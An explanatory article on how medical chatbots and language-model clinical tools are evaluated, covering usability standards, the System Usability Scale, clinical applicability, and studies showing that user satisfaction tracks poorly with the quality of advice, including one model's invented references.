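# Usability and clinical applicability in the evaluation of medical chatbots and language-model tools

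## What do usability and clinical applicability mean for a medical chatbot?

A medical chatbot is a computer program that answers questions about health in ordinary conversation, usually for patients or the public. Older ones followed a script. Most of those that have appeared since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate written replies. Tools for doctors and nurses now use these models too. People who build, buy or study such tools usually evaluate them by asking users whether they were easy and pleasant to use, or by asking experts to rate their answers. Neither method shows whether anyone gets better care. The terms add to the difficulty because many evaluations apply only part of the precise definition of "usability", and "clinical applicability" has no agreed definition.

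Health in ChatGPT, a chatbot for patients, launched in the United States on 23 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that ChatGPT can take this information into account in their conversations. Patients read the replies and act on them themselves, with no clinician in between.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has tried two designs of AI Consult, a language-model tool for clinicians. In the February 2024 version, a clinician clicked a button in the electronic medical record during a visit, chose what to have reviewed, such as the documentation or the management of the patient, and received comments from the model. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used it in only about 60% of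 visits and in many cases did not act on correct comments. In January 2025 Penda rebuilt AI Consult as a safety net that runs automatically. This is clinical decision support built into the record, meaning that it gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they are making decisions. Whenever a clinician leaves a field such as diagnosis or medications, the model checks the record so far. The clinician then sees a green tick, a yellow bell to open or ignore, or a red pop-up to acknowledge before continuing. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, wrote the study, which should be kept in mind when interpreting its results.

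### Usability

The standard definition of usability comes from *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization. It defines usability as the extent to which specified users can use a product, system or service to reach specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is how well their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. The context of use includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and the technical, social and organisational environment.

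On this definition, usability is an outcome of use rather than a property of the product, so a chatbot can only be judged usable for particular users, purposes and settings. A chatbot that works well for a nurse at a quiet desk with a fast connection may be nearly useless to the same nurse on a crowded ward where the network drops.

Whether a chatbot is effective depends on the user's goal. Suppose a man asks one about a rash. If his goal is a clear reply, the chatbot is effective as soon as he gets one. If his goal is to treat the rash correctly, effectiveness covers much of what a doctor would call clinical benefit, and a fluent wrong answer is a usability failure. The standard does not rule out this second goal, but an evaluator who adopts it has to find out what the rash was and what the man did about it, which cannot be learned from a questionnaire about the chatbot.

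User experience is broader than usability in one respect, because ISO defines it as a person's perceptions and responses that result from using a system or expecting to use it. It therefore includes emotions, beliefs and comfort before, during and after use, and even the effect of a brand. If a patient trusts a chatbot because she knows the company's name, that trust is part of her user experience even before she types anything. ISO separately defines harm from use as negative consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, and the person harmed need not be the user. This matters in medicine because a clinician may be pleased with a tool whose mistakes harm patients.

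The questionnaires in common use measure much less. The systematic review *Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of method. In inspection, experts check a system against guidelines. In testing, researchers watch people perform tasks and count, for example, how many they complete. In inquiry, researchers ask people what they thought. Questionnaires such as the System Usability Scale, which has ten items on perceived ease of use, belong to inquiry. They are inexpensive, and researchers have checked their reliability, but they record what users think of their own success. The review covers 127 studies and warns that these questionnaires may miss key dimensions of a chatbot's usability, including conversational quality. It included only studies that used validated questionnaires, so it cannot show how often researchers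 use the other methods. Only 44 of the 127 studies had people use the chatbot continuously over a longer period.

### Clinical applicability

Writers on medical AI use several related terms, such as clinical utility and clinical readiness, and disagree about what they require. Lobig, Graham and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing patient outcomes*, discuss this disagreement for AI tools that read medical images. Some people think it is enough for a tool to change treatment, while others want proof that patients fare better than they would under standard care. Health insurers mostly want that proof, whereas hospitals can infer a benefit or try a product for a while. Lobig and colleagues, who worked for the drug company Bayer and the consultancy Guidehouse, point out that long outcome studies are expensive for developers, and they favour accepting shorter-term measures that have a known link to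 later outcomes. But they do not count efficiency alone as clinical utility, and a little under half of the 294 imaging applications they examined served mainly to make the department run more efficiently.

From here on, clinical applicability means how far a tool improves decisions and care in a particular setting, given its patients, staff and resources. The setting matters because a tool may need to be adapted to it. Penda wrote Kenyan clinical guidelines into its model's instructions, and AI Consult would need different ones in Oslo. The definition also allows for both sides of the dispute above, since a tool may improve decisions without any visible effect on patients. An evaluation should report whether it found better decisions or an effect on patients.

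Accuracy is different from usability and clinical applicability, and most published work on chatbots as an aid to clinical decisions concerns accuracy or something close to it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) found 77 studies with that purpose, and in 60 of them researchers assessed the chatbot's output. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability evaluation, which tests whether a model has the knowledge and reasoning that medicine requires, from clinical application evaluation, which tests how it performs in its intended setting. The primer also gives an example of how accuracy can mislead. If 5% of medical notes record a condition, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but misses every patient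 who has it.

Accuracy scores can also miss that some errors harm patients more than others. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, a study of an AI tool that screens colon biopsies, criticises developers for usually presenting results in statistical terms without considering what the errors would do to patients. A model can also reach the right answer after a poor consultation. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested language models by having them interview simulated patients built from real health records. The models scored between 4.43 and 4.99 out of 5 for their questioning skills, yet they repeated questions, left out the patient's medical history and handled uncertainty badly. Because the consultations were simulated, they also don't show what happens in a clinic.

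### Five links between a usable tool and a healthier patient

The "information value chain" described by health informatics specialist Enrico Coiera in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure* (2019) connects the use of a system to patient outcomes. A person interacts with the system, receives information from it, changes a decision, and alters the care given, which may change what happens to the patient. For a chatbot or decision-support tool, it helps to use slightly different links: the tool is usable, its advice is correct, the user follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice, the decision improves, and the patient benefits. The correctness of the advice and the user's response to it are separate links because a language model can be fluent and wrong. The decision link includes Coiera's change in care.

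Coiera argues that a good result at one link does not guarantee a good result at the next. For example, a mother brings her four-year-old daughter, who has had a fever for two days, to a small clinic in a district where malaria is common. The girl needs a malaria test. The clinician types the symptoms into a chatbot and within seconds gets a clear, courteous reply, which the clinician would rate highly. The reply attributes the fever to a cold and recommends rest and fluids. That might be sensible advice in a city without malaria, but it is wrong for this girl, even though the tool is usable.

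Now suppose the reply correctly recommends the test. The clinician has thirty people waiting and already suspects a throat infection, so she ignores the advice and prescribes an antibiotic.

Or she reads the reply, agrees with it and orders the test. If she orders that test for every feverish child anyway, she has relied on the tool correctly, but her decision is no better than it would have been without it. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes the same failure in intensive care. It gives the hypothetical example of an alert that predicts, almost perfectly, which patients will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. Staff already check such patients every hour, and there may be no reason to step up treatment yet, so the alert may give them nothing new to do.

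Finally, suppose the tool does change the clinician's decision. Without it, the clinician would have given the girl the antibiotic. With it, the clinician tests her for malaria, the test is positive, and she is prescribed the right antimalarial drug. But her mother can afford only half the course, and three days later the girl is back and worse. Or the test is negative, the clinician rightly withholds the antibiotic, and the girl recovers by the weekend, as she would have with the antibiotic. In both cases the tool improved the decision but not the girl's recovery. A recovery is also poor evidence that the advice was right, since many feverish children get well regardless of treatment.

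Coiera assigns a probability to each transition from one step to the next. Even if each of the five transitions had a 90% chance of occurring, given that the earlier ones had occurred, all five would occur in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵).

Not every tool should have to satisfy the whole chain. Coiera's example is a video service that saves patients the trip to a good doctor. The service is a success if patients' health stays the same and it costs less than the travel it replaces. A chatbot that only shortens paperwork should be judged the same way. A chatbot that gives advice about diagnosis or treatment should have to satisfy the whole chain, because its advice is meant to change decisions.

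Researchers check the last two links with different kinds of measure. A process measure records what clinicians did, such as whether the diagnosis or treatment was appropriate. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, admission to hospital or death. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the United States Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), notes that outcomes may look like the gold standard but depend on many things beyond care providers' control. McKinney and colleagues say that a trial therefore has to balance clear attribution against clinical meaning.

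Measures of what clinicians do and measures of what happens to patients can give different results. At Penda, independent physicians who read the records judged that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without it. When staff later telephoned patients, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The review *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways* describes a similar case. A research team first judged an AI tool by "serious illness conversations" between clinicians and patients, assuming these would lead to less aggressive treatment near death. When the team looked instead at hospice enrolment, length of stay, deaths in hospital and intensive care at the end of life, it found no effect.

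### Reading the numbers

Studies of these tools report their results in a few standard forms. In an invented example that illustrates most of them, clinicians make an error in 20 of 100 visits without a tool and in 10 of 100 with it.

The odds of an error are the number of visits with an error divided by the number without, which is 20/80, or 0.25, in the first group and 10/90, or 0.11, in the second. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, about 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The risk of an error is half as high in the second group (10% versus 20%), so the odds ratio makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. This exaggeration grows as the event becomes more common.

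A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. More exactly, if researchers repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. In the example, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.20 to 1.01. Because it includes 1, the halving of errors seen in only 200 visits is compatible with no effect. With ten times as many visits and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.34 to 0.58.

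The number needed to treat is how many patients must receive an intervention for one more of them to benefit, and it equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. Here that is 1/0.10, or 10 visits for each error avoided. Korom and colleagues report 18.1 visits for each diagnostic error avoided and 13.9 for each treatment error. Treatment errors fell by a smaller proportion (13%) than diagnostic errors, but they were more common to begin with, so more of them were avoided. Both figures measure errors avoided, not whether patients recovered.

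Drug trials usually randomise patients, but trials of tools that advise clinicians often randomise the clinicians or whole institutions, because a doctor can apply what she learned from the tool to patients in the comparison group. Clinicians did learn from the tool in the Penda study, which also assigned it by clinician. The share of visits in which AI Consult first returned a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among its users during the study. Randomising clinicians or institutions makes the results less precise, since patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care. If each clinician sees a hundred patients and 2% of the variation in results lies between clinicians, the trial is about as informative as one a third of its size that randomised patients individually.

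## What do current evaluations measure?

Researchers usually evaluate medical chatbots with user questionnaires, which assess whether the tool is usable, or expert ratings, which assess whether its advice is correct. Usability and correctness are only the first two steps toward improving patients' health. Broader frameworks exist, but most published studies assess only one of these two steps, partly because both methods are quick and neither requires a patient.

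### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke devised the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986 and called it "quick and dirty" when he published it ten years later. After a session, each user rates ten statements about the system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, so the evaluator subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer and subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5. Each statement then contributes 0 to 4 points, and the evaluator multiplies the sum by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100.

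Suppose a nurse has just tried a chatbot and gives these answers (the statements are shortened here):

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 5 | 4 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 1 | 4 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help to use it | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
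| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 1 | 4 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot before I could start | 2 | 3 |

Her points add up to 34, and 34 × 2.5 = 85. That is a good score. Ulster University, whose researchers have designed their own questionnaire for chatbots, gives 68 as the benchmark. The score is not a percentage, so it does not mean that 85% of her tasks went well or that 85% of users were happy.

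None of the ten statements is about whether the advice was correct or whether it changed what the nurse did, although Brooke's own definition of usability was wider. *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for research on people and robots, quotes him as including "the quality of the output of those tasks" in effectiveness. For a medical chatbot, the output is the advice or the decision that follows from it. The entry credits Brooke with items that capture usability as he defined it, which seems generous, at least for this part of the definition.

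The clinician in the malaria example, whose chatbot blamed a feverish girl's illness on a cold, could give the same answers as the nurse, for a score of 85. The score could still be 85 if the chatbot had correctly recommended a malaria test. A user who discovers a mistake will probably rate the tool lower, but people usually fill in the SUS right after a session, before they have had a chance to find out.

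Two of the statements fit medicine particularly badly. One is about wanting to use the system often, but someone who consults a chatbot once, to decide whether a child's rash needs a doctor tonight, has no reason to want that. The other, the ninth, is about the user's confidence. A clinician who feels sure of herself adds up to four points to the total before scaling, whether the advice she follows is right or wrong.

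### How the SUS became the usual choice

The SUS owes its position partly to the inconsistent way researchers had measured usability. Abd-Alrazaq, Safi and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Metrics Used to Evaluate Health Care Chatbots*, reviewed 65 studies, 53 of them of chatbots that followed fixed rules. Of the 37 studies that assessed usability, 24 used a single survey question, nine used an established questionnaire such as the SUS, three used several questions written by the researchers, and one observed people using the chatbot. Results gathered in such different ways cannot be compared, so Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues proposed the SUS as a leading candidate for a standard measure. It is free to use and works with any technology, and Brooke intended it for comparing products.

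They also suggested counting the turns in each conversation as a standard measure of social engagement, an idea borrowed from XiaoIce, a companionship chatbot. The count is objective but hard to interpret in medicine. A man who describes crushing chest pain should be told to call an ambulance, and the conversation should end there. Forty turns might mean that a patient found the chatbot engaging or that she could not get a clear answer.

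Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues called the effect on clinical outcomes the ultimate measure of success, and did not present any of these measures as a substitute for it. But a trial of clinical outcomes may need a large number of participants, and if the chatbot turns out not to work, its developers learn little from the trial about why. They therefore recommended checking first whether the chatbot understands people and responds sensibly, then asking users about usability and engagement, and using the results to decide whether a clinical trial is worth the expense. In the same 2020 review, they cautioned that tests by Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues (2019), in *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot*, had suggested that conventional usability methods may be less accurate for health chatbots than for other software.

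### A questionnaire made for chatbots

In those 2019 tests, Holmes and colleagues also made the first use of a questionnaire designed for chatbots, Ulster University's *Chatbot Usability Questionnaire*. Its sixteen statements form eight pairs, each with one favourable and one unfavourable statement. The pairs cover the chatbot's personality, welcome, explanation of its purpose, ease of navigation, understanding of the user, relevance of responses, error handling and overall ease of use. Users answer from 1 to 5, as with the SUS. Each statement contributes 0 to 4 points, and the evaluator converts the total, at most 64, to a score out of 100. In the guide's worked example, 51 points becomes 79.7.

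This questionnaire comes closer than the SUS to measuring the quality of the advice, because users judge whether the responses were "useful, appropriate and informative". But the answer is still the user's opinion, and the statement combines three judgements. A patient can tell whether a reply about her chest pain was informative, but whether it was appropriate depends on what was wrong with her, which is often what she was trying to find out.

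The evidence that the questionnaire works is modest. In *Towards validating a chatbot usability scale* (2023), 26 people rated three chatbots that the researchers had picked as good, average and poor in usability, and rated them again about two weeks later. The scores distinguished the three chatbots, and people's two sets of answers agreed fairly well (a correlation above 0.7, where 1 is the maximum). A statistical analysis grouped the statements under four themes: personality, user experience, error handling and the introduction the chatbot gives to new users. Each person completed six questionnaires, so the 156 responses are not independent. Ulster University lists the small sample as a limitation and recommends further tests with other kinds of chatbot, including health chatbots. The study did not test whether the questionnaire can distinguish a chatbot that gives sound medical advice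 from one that does not.

### What the scores look like across studies

*Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents*, a 2026 review of 127 studies, found that 91 used the System Usability Scale (SUS). Six used the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, although the reviewers considered it the only one of the ten instruments they found that specifically suits conversational agents. Studies outside the review probably use less rigorous measures, because the reviewers excluded many whose researchers had written their own questions and never validated them.

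SUS scores were generally high. The table gives the median for each type of agent across all studies, in studies of adults, and in studies of older adults. An embodied agent is one with an animated body or face.

| Type of agent | All studies | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.7 | 79.5 | 64.1 |
| Voice | 69.6 | 72.1 | 59.7 |
| Embodied | 72.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 |
| All types | not given | 77.5 | 63.6 |

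The medians are safer to use than the extremes, because the review's tables give different lowest and highest scores. One table gives a SUS range of 51.4 to 93.8, while another includes scores of 30.1 and 97.

Text agents score about ten points above the benchmark of 68 overall, but below it in studies of older adults. Older people are more likely to have several illnesses at once, so the people who most need health advice seem to find these tools hardest to use. Only 875 of the 7,040 participants were older adults. Different research teams also tested different chatbots on different people, so something other than age could explain part of the gap. For voice and embodied agents, the difference between adults and older adults was not statistically significant, possibly because there were few studies.

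Many of the studies are also too small to give a precise score. Of the 127, 71 had 30 participants or fewer. Individual SUS scores commonly have a standard deviation of around 20 points, so the 95% confidence interval for an average from 30 users extends 7 or 8 points either way. A chatbot that scores 75 in such a study could have a true average of 68 or 82. The median study of an embodied agent had 18 participants, which gives a margin of about 10 points, larger than the gap between the median scores for text and voice.

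Testing conditions were also often unlike those of actual care. Researchers questioned people only once in 84 studies and followed participants over time in the other 43, most often for 12 weeks and in one case for 24. In about half of the studies all the participants were healthy adults, and one study compared a chatbot with usual care. Few of these chatbots resemble current ones, since the reviewers identified large language models in only six studies. The reviewers also excluded tools for clinicians, so the medians do not show what a doctor would think of a tool like AI Consult.

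### Rating the answers

Since ChatGPT appeared, researchers have studied the models more than their users. In an output evaluation, researchers assess a chatbot's replies without anyone putting them to use. They might write thirty short patient descriptions, paste each into a chatbot, and ask two specialists to grade the replies for accuracy and completeness, or to compare them with what a doctor wrote.

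Wang and colleagues sorted 286 studies of language-model chatbots by how close their evidence came to actual use. A study could supply more than one kind of evidence. The most distant kind, evaluation of the chatbot's output, appeared in 184 studies (64.3%). In 127 (44.4%), people reported their own attitudes or use. In 45 (15.7%), participants used a chatbot as the researchers instructed, for example in an experiment. Seven studies (2.4%) documented use that people had chosen for themselves, through logs, records or direct observation. Fifty-two studies had no human participants, and 85 others used people only to rate the chatbot's output or provide material for comparison.

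The count is limited because Wang and colleagues stopped searching in July 2025 and included only peer-reviewed articles in English, and because 88% of the studies involved ChatGPT. More recent work may differ. Still, output ratings also predominated in the studies of clinical decision support, which is meant to affect what clinicians do.

Evaluating a tool's output gives developers information that they need before anyone uses the tool and that no user questionnaire could provide. In one test on bipolar depression, researchers added clinical guidelines to the model's instructions, and its treatment choices came closer to those of experts. Some of its answers still included poor or contraindicated options, meaning treatments that could harm that particular patient. Other researchers found that more structured prompts made summaries of clinical information more adequate but also increased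 the amount of invented content.

In these evaluations, researchers write the questions that users would ask. A doctor who writes a test case knows which facts matter and includes them, but a worried mother may mention a fever and leave out last week's trip to a region with malaria. The chatbot may then give her a worse reply than it gives the doctor. Wang and colleagues note that the results depend on the prompts and criteria that researchers choose, which makes it hard to compare one study with another or with ordinary use. Even if a reply is perfect, the reader may not understand it, believe it or act on it.

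Self-reports also have a weakness, because people can misjudge how a tool affects them. Wang and colleagues describe a pilot of a chatbot that helped clinicians with their electronic inboxes. The clinicians said that the work felt less demanding and that they were less exhausted, but the researchers measured no time savings. Feeling less exhausted is a real benefit, but a hospital that bought the tool to free up time for appointments would have been disappointed, and it could not have foreseen this from a survey alone.

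Output rating and usability testing, even together, therefore don't show whether clinicians make better decisions with a tool. A tool could score 85 on the SUS and answer 95% of test cases accurately without improving those decisions. Neither method would have revealed, for example, that Penda's clinicians often did not act on correct comments from the first version of AI Consult.

### Where outcomes would be easy to measure

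Researchers sometimes defend the lack of outcome data by arguing that health outcomes are slow or expensive to measure, or hard to define. Diabetes, high blood pressure and obesity are a fair test of that defence because clinics routinely measure blood sugar, blood pressure and weight. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model chatbots for patients with these and related conditions. Half of the studies were technical, such as descriptions of prototypes or tests on simulated patients. In the other 19, patients, clinicians or other evaluators assessed the chatbot.

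Among those 19, researchers reported acceptability or satisfaction in ten, perceived empathy or social support in six, and usability in five. They reported effects on behaviour in four and physical or health-status measurements in three. One of the three was a pilot study of 50 patients with high blood pressure in Nigeria, with no comparison group. Another was a randomised trial of 160 adults in Malaysia who wanted to manage their weight. The third, from China, had one participant, whose own experience was the subject of the study.

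Users generally found these chatbots usable and helpful, and there were some encouraging short-term signs, such as gains in knowledge. Evidence of lasting effects on health was sparse. Difficulty of measurement doesn't seem to be the main reason, since researchers evidently did not measure blood pressure even though it is easy to do. Lack of time is a more likely reason, because most of these studies were short and blood sugar and weight take months to change meaningfully.

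Harm received even less attention. Several studies recorded inaccurate or incomplete advice, particularly in dangerous situations such as choosing an insulin dose or responding to sudden heart symptoms. Yet 15 of the 38 publications describe no safeguards or human oversight, and almost none report systematic monitoring of harmful events. Zhao and colleagues conclude that early studies of usability and perceived empathy are informative but should not replace studies in real care. The sequence that Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues recommended in 2020 made sense, but few researchers have completed it.

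### The case for testing usability

Usability testing is still worthwhile, because a tool cannot help people who are unable to use it, however good its advice. The first version of AI Consult could not improve the many visits in which clinicians never opened it. According to the review of 127 studies, a well-designed interaction does not guarantee that a health tool works, but a poor one can limit how well it works. Usability testing is also quick and cheap. A team can give twenty people a ten-item questionnaire in a week, whereas a randomised trial may take years. Running the trial first risks spending the money on a tool that fails because patients could not work out how to use it.

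Safety is another reason. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published the final version of its current advice to manufacturers in August 2026. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) recommends design processes that reduce "use errors", meaning mistakes people make in operating a device, and the harm that follows from them. According to the 2016 edition, manufacturers cannot anticipate many use errors until they simulate the use of the device and observe it, which is a practical reason to watch people instead of only asking them. Some chatbots fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, but people can still misuse them.

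*Human factors validation study of an artificial neural network‑based preoperative decision‑support tool* (Allfelt, Bendahl and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference the observation makes. It tested a web calculator, not a chatbot. A doctor enters details about a woman with breast cancer and her tumour, and the calculator estimates the probability that the lymph nodes in her armpit are free of cancer. If the probability is high enough, the surgeon may decide not to remove any nodes for testing. The worst error would be a falsely reassuring result, because it could leave cancer in the nodes undetected.

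Twenty surgeons and oncologists from four hospitals worked through five invented cases. A test leader and an observer separately recorded each doctor's performance on each task as correct use, use error, use difficulty or close call. They then marked the task as a pass or a fail. The team had decided beforehand that at least 90% of the doctors should pass each task. Afterwards the doctors filled in the SUS and a short satisfaction questionnaire.

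The mean SUS score was 89.5, which would normally count as excellent, and satisfaction averaged 6.3 out of 7. But in each of the four cases that required it, three of the twenty doctors failed to reset the calculator before entering the next patient. The team had classed this task as critical to safety, and the 85% pass rate was below the threshold. Three doctors also got the first calculation wrong, and two made errors in each later case that required a new calculation. The observers noticed that the calculator accepted impossible values for age and tumour size, and that doctors could accidentally change a number while scrolling.

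People who change a number without noticing won't report the error on a form. An earlier round of testing had suggested the same problem. None of the six people who answered questions after using the calculator reported a serious usability problem, although the testing had raised concerns about incorrect data entry and misread results. The team redesigned the interface after the twenty-doctor study.

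The study also suggests that small samples are better used to find usability problems than to estimate average scores, which takes far more people to do precisely. Allfelt and colleagues cite FDA guidance that 20 participants will find at least 95% of the usability problems in a device, and 98.5% on average. A mean SUS of 78 from a chatbot study with 20 participants is an imprecise estimate, but watching the same 20 people use the chatbot could have revealed most of the places where users go wrong.

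The calculator's faults have plausible equivalents in chatbots. Continuing in the same conversation for the next patient is like not pressing the calculator's reset button, and the model may mix the first patient's medicines into its advice about the second. A patient may stop reading before the sentence that tells him to go to hospital. Someone with poor eyesight may type 50 instead of 5.0 for a blood sugar reading and receive an alarming answer. An observer with a checklist could count how often each of these happens, and the count would measure effectiveness as ISO defines it, which the SUS does not.

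Observation also has limits. Allfelt and colleagues gave each doctor one hour, with invented patients and an instruction sheet. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, a 2026 study of a tool for the staff who run the heart-lung machine during operations, notes that usability evaluations do not capture how people adapt to a system's errors or how their reliance on it changes over time. A doctor who checks every figure while an observer sits beside her may have stopped checking by her third month with the tool.

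## Do satisfied users get better advice?

A satisfaction score would be a convenient substitute for a clinical evaluation if people were reliably happier with better advice. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, point out that many studies of language models in medicine use doctors' satisfaction as a measure of answer quality. Their own study compared satisfaction against the references cited in the answers, which an outsider could check.

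### Five doctors and their references

The study took place at Soroka University Medical Center, a 1,191-bed teaching hospital in southern Israel. The five participating doctors treated complex cases every day, in fields from obstetric anaesthesiology to paediatric endocrinology, but had no formal training with language models. Each chose dilemmas about real patients that they could not settle without consulting the medical literature.

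In the first stage, each doctor took five dilemmas to three models: OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, its reasoning model o1, and OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians that draws on medical literature. Doctors could ask each model up to ten questions per dilemma. They then rated the final answer from 1 to 5 on eight statements, such as that it was reliable, relevant, clear and of the right length.

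In the second stage, each doctor submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to each, without knowing where the answers came from. Research staff had obtained three of the answers from the same models, and a human researcher had written the fourth after searching the literature by hand. All four had the same layout, length and style.

The median satisfaction with the models' answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages. Doctors were about as satisfied with answers someone else had obtained as with answers they had obtained themselves (p = 0.90, so any difference could easily be due to chance).

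The references varied far more than the ratings. The models cited 1,344 works, 298 of which did not exist. Almost all of these came from o1, which invented about 65% of its 441 references. OpenEvidence and the human researcher invented none. This difference did not make the doctors less satisfied with o1 or more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across all the models' answers, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the references.

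The doctors did notice some differences in quality. In the second stage, they rated the human researcher's answers significantly higher than the models' for reliability, new information and clarity. Three significant differences among eight statements is more than chance would usually produce. But the overall median was 4.0 for both kinds of answer, and the difference in overall scores was not significant (p = 0.10). Averaging the eight statements seems to have hidden most of the differences the doctors noticed.

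The study had only five raters, all in one hospital. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that their sample could detect a difference of a quarter to half a point on the five-point scale, so they could have missed a smaller one. Several of them also worked for the study's sponsor, although the researcher who did the analysis took no part in collecting the data.

The larger problem is that checking references is only an indirect test of clinical validity. An answer can recommend the right dose and support it with a paper that does not exist, or cite a real trial and misread it. The hospital's ethics board did not allow the doctors to use the answers to treat patients, and nobody assessed whether the advice was correct. None of the eight statements mentioned references, so a doctor who never looked one up had no reason to mark o1 down. The study does show that a doctor can give an answer 4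 out of 5 when most of its references are fictitious.

### What caregivers say they want

Huang, Cecil and colleagues (*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, 2026) asked which qualities of an answer make people satisfied with it. They used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit 191 people in the United States who were the main caregivers of a child. Doctors at Children's Hospital Los Angeles vetted 40 questions about common childhood infections, and GPT-4o answered each one in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver evaluated two answers to each of three questions, for a total of 1,146 evaluations.

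Before seeing any answers, the caregivers rated the importance of eight qualities. They could give no more than three qualities the same rating, so they couldn't call everything very important. They then rated each answer on the same eight qualities and gave it an overall satisfaction score. A statistical model estimated how strongly each quality predicted the overall score when the other seven stayed the same. Each odds ratio in the table is for one extra point on that quality.

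| Quality | Importance before seeing answers | Odds ratio for overall satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 | 1.95–3.27 |
| Thoroughness (depth) | Middle | 2.15 | 1.69–2.73 |
| Accuracy | Top | 1.81 | 1.38–2.36 |
| Readability and style | Bottom | 1.75 | 1.43–2.13 |
| Credibility | Top | 1.52 | 1.19–1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | Bottom | 1.48 | 1.27–1.72 |
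| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 | 1.14–1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | Middle | 1.05 | 0.82–1.33 |

More than 80% of caregivers had rated accuracy and credibility as highly important, but usefulness and thoroughness were better predictors of satisfaction. Readability, which few had ranked near the top in importance, predicted satisfaction about as well as accuracy did. Huang and colleagues conclude that what people prioritize in advance differs from what satisfies them in practice.

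The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the intervals for usefulness and accuracy overlap and their order is uncertain. Usefulness is also close in meaning to satisfaction, so it would predict satisfaction strongly almost by definition.

"Accuracy" in the table means how correct the answer seemed to the caregiver. Huang and colleagues deliberately left out qualities that take medical training to judge, such as whether an answer agrees with clinical guidelines or could cause harm. That was sensible for a survey of parents, but because the survey did not grade the answers, it could not show whether satisfied caregivers had received better advice.

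The written comments are more informative than the scores. The most common complaint was that an answer was too long (120 of 415 negative comments), followed by a lack of detail (116). The two complaints are compatible because people who wanted more detail often wanted to know specific things: which symptoms to watch for, what to do now, and when to see a doctor. One participant said that vague guidance could keep a family at home when the child should already be in the emergency room. A clinician reviewing the chatbot would want to know that, and could not learn it from an average satisfaction score of about 4.

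Other preferences are a poor guide to quality. Some caregivers named the website WebMD as a credible source, but Huang and colleagues caution that such sources are not always accurate. Caregivers welcomed a warning to consult a doctor on questions about doses or serious symptoms, but on minor questions some found it patronising or lost confidence in the advice. Eighteen participants rejected any show of empathy from a machine, and one said it made the information less believable. A developer could adjust tone and warnings to maximise satisfaction without improving the advice.

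### Who is able to judge an answer?

The Soroka doctors at least had the training to find a mistake if they looked for one. A more mixed group judged RadioBot, a chatbot that answers questions about scans and how to prepare for them. Infante, Perna and colleagues built it on GPT-4o and documents from American radiology societies (*Artificial Intelligence for Individualized Radiological Dialogue*, 2025). Four patients, four residents (doctors in specialist training) and four specialists, two of them radiologists, asked it their own questions and scored the replies from 0 to 5.

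Each group gave 40 scores, which averaged 4.425 for patients, 4.250 for residents and 3.775 for specialists. Patients gave 21 fives and no score below three, while specialists gave nine fives and four twos.

Infante and colleagues attribute the pattern to experts' prior knowledge, which made the replies less informative to them, though they valued the time saved. That may be part of the explanation, but the scale did not measure how new the information was. A score of 5 meant perfect understanding of the question and a precise answer, and a 2 meant poor understanding with only a little valuable information. By those definitions, the specialists reported faults that the patients did not. The specialists may also have asked harder questions, since all participants wrote their own. With four people in each group and no statistical analysis, the order of the three averages could be due to chance.

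The scale is a problem whatever the explanation. Like the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, it relied on patients to judge answers to questions they had asked because they did not know the answers.

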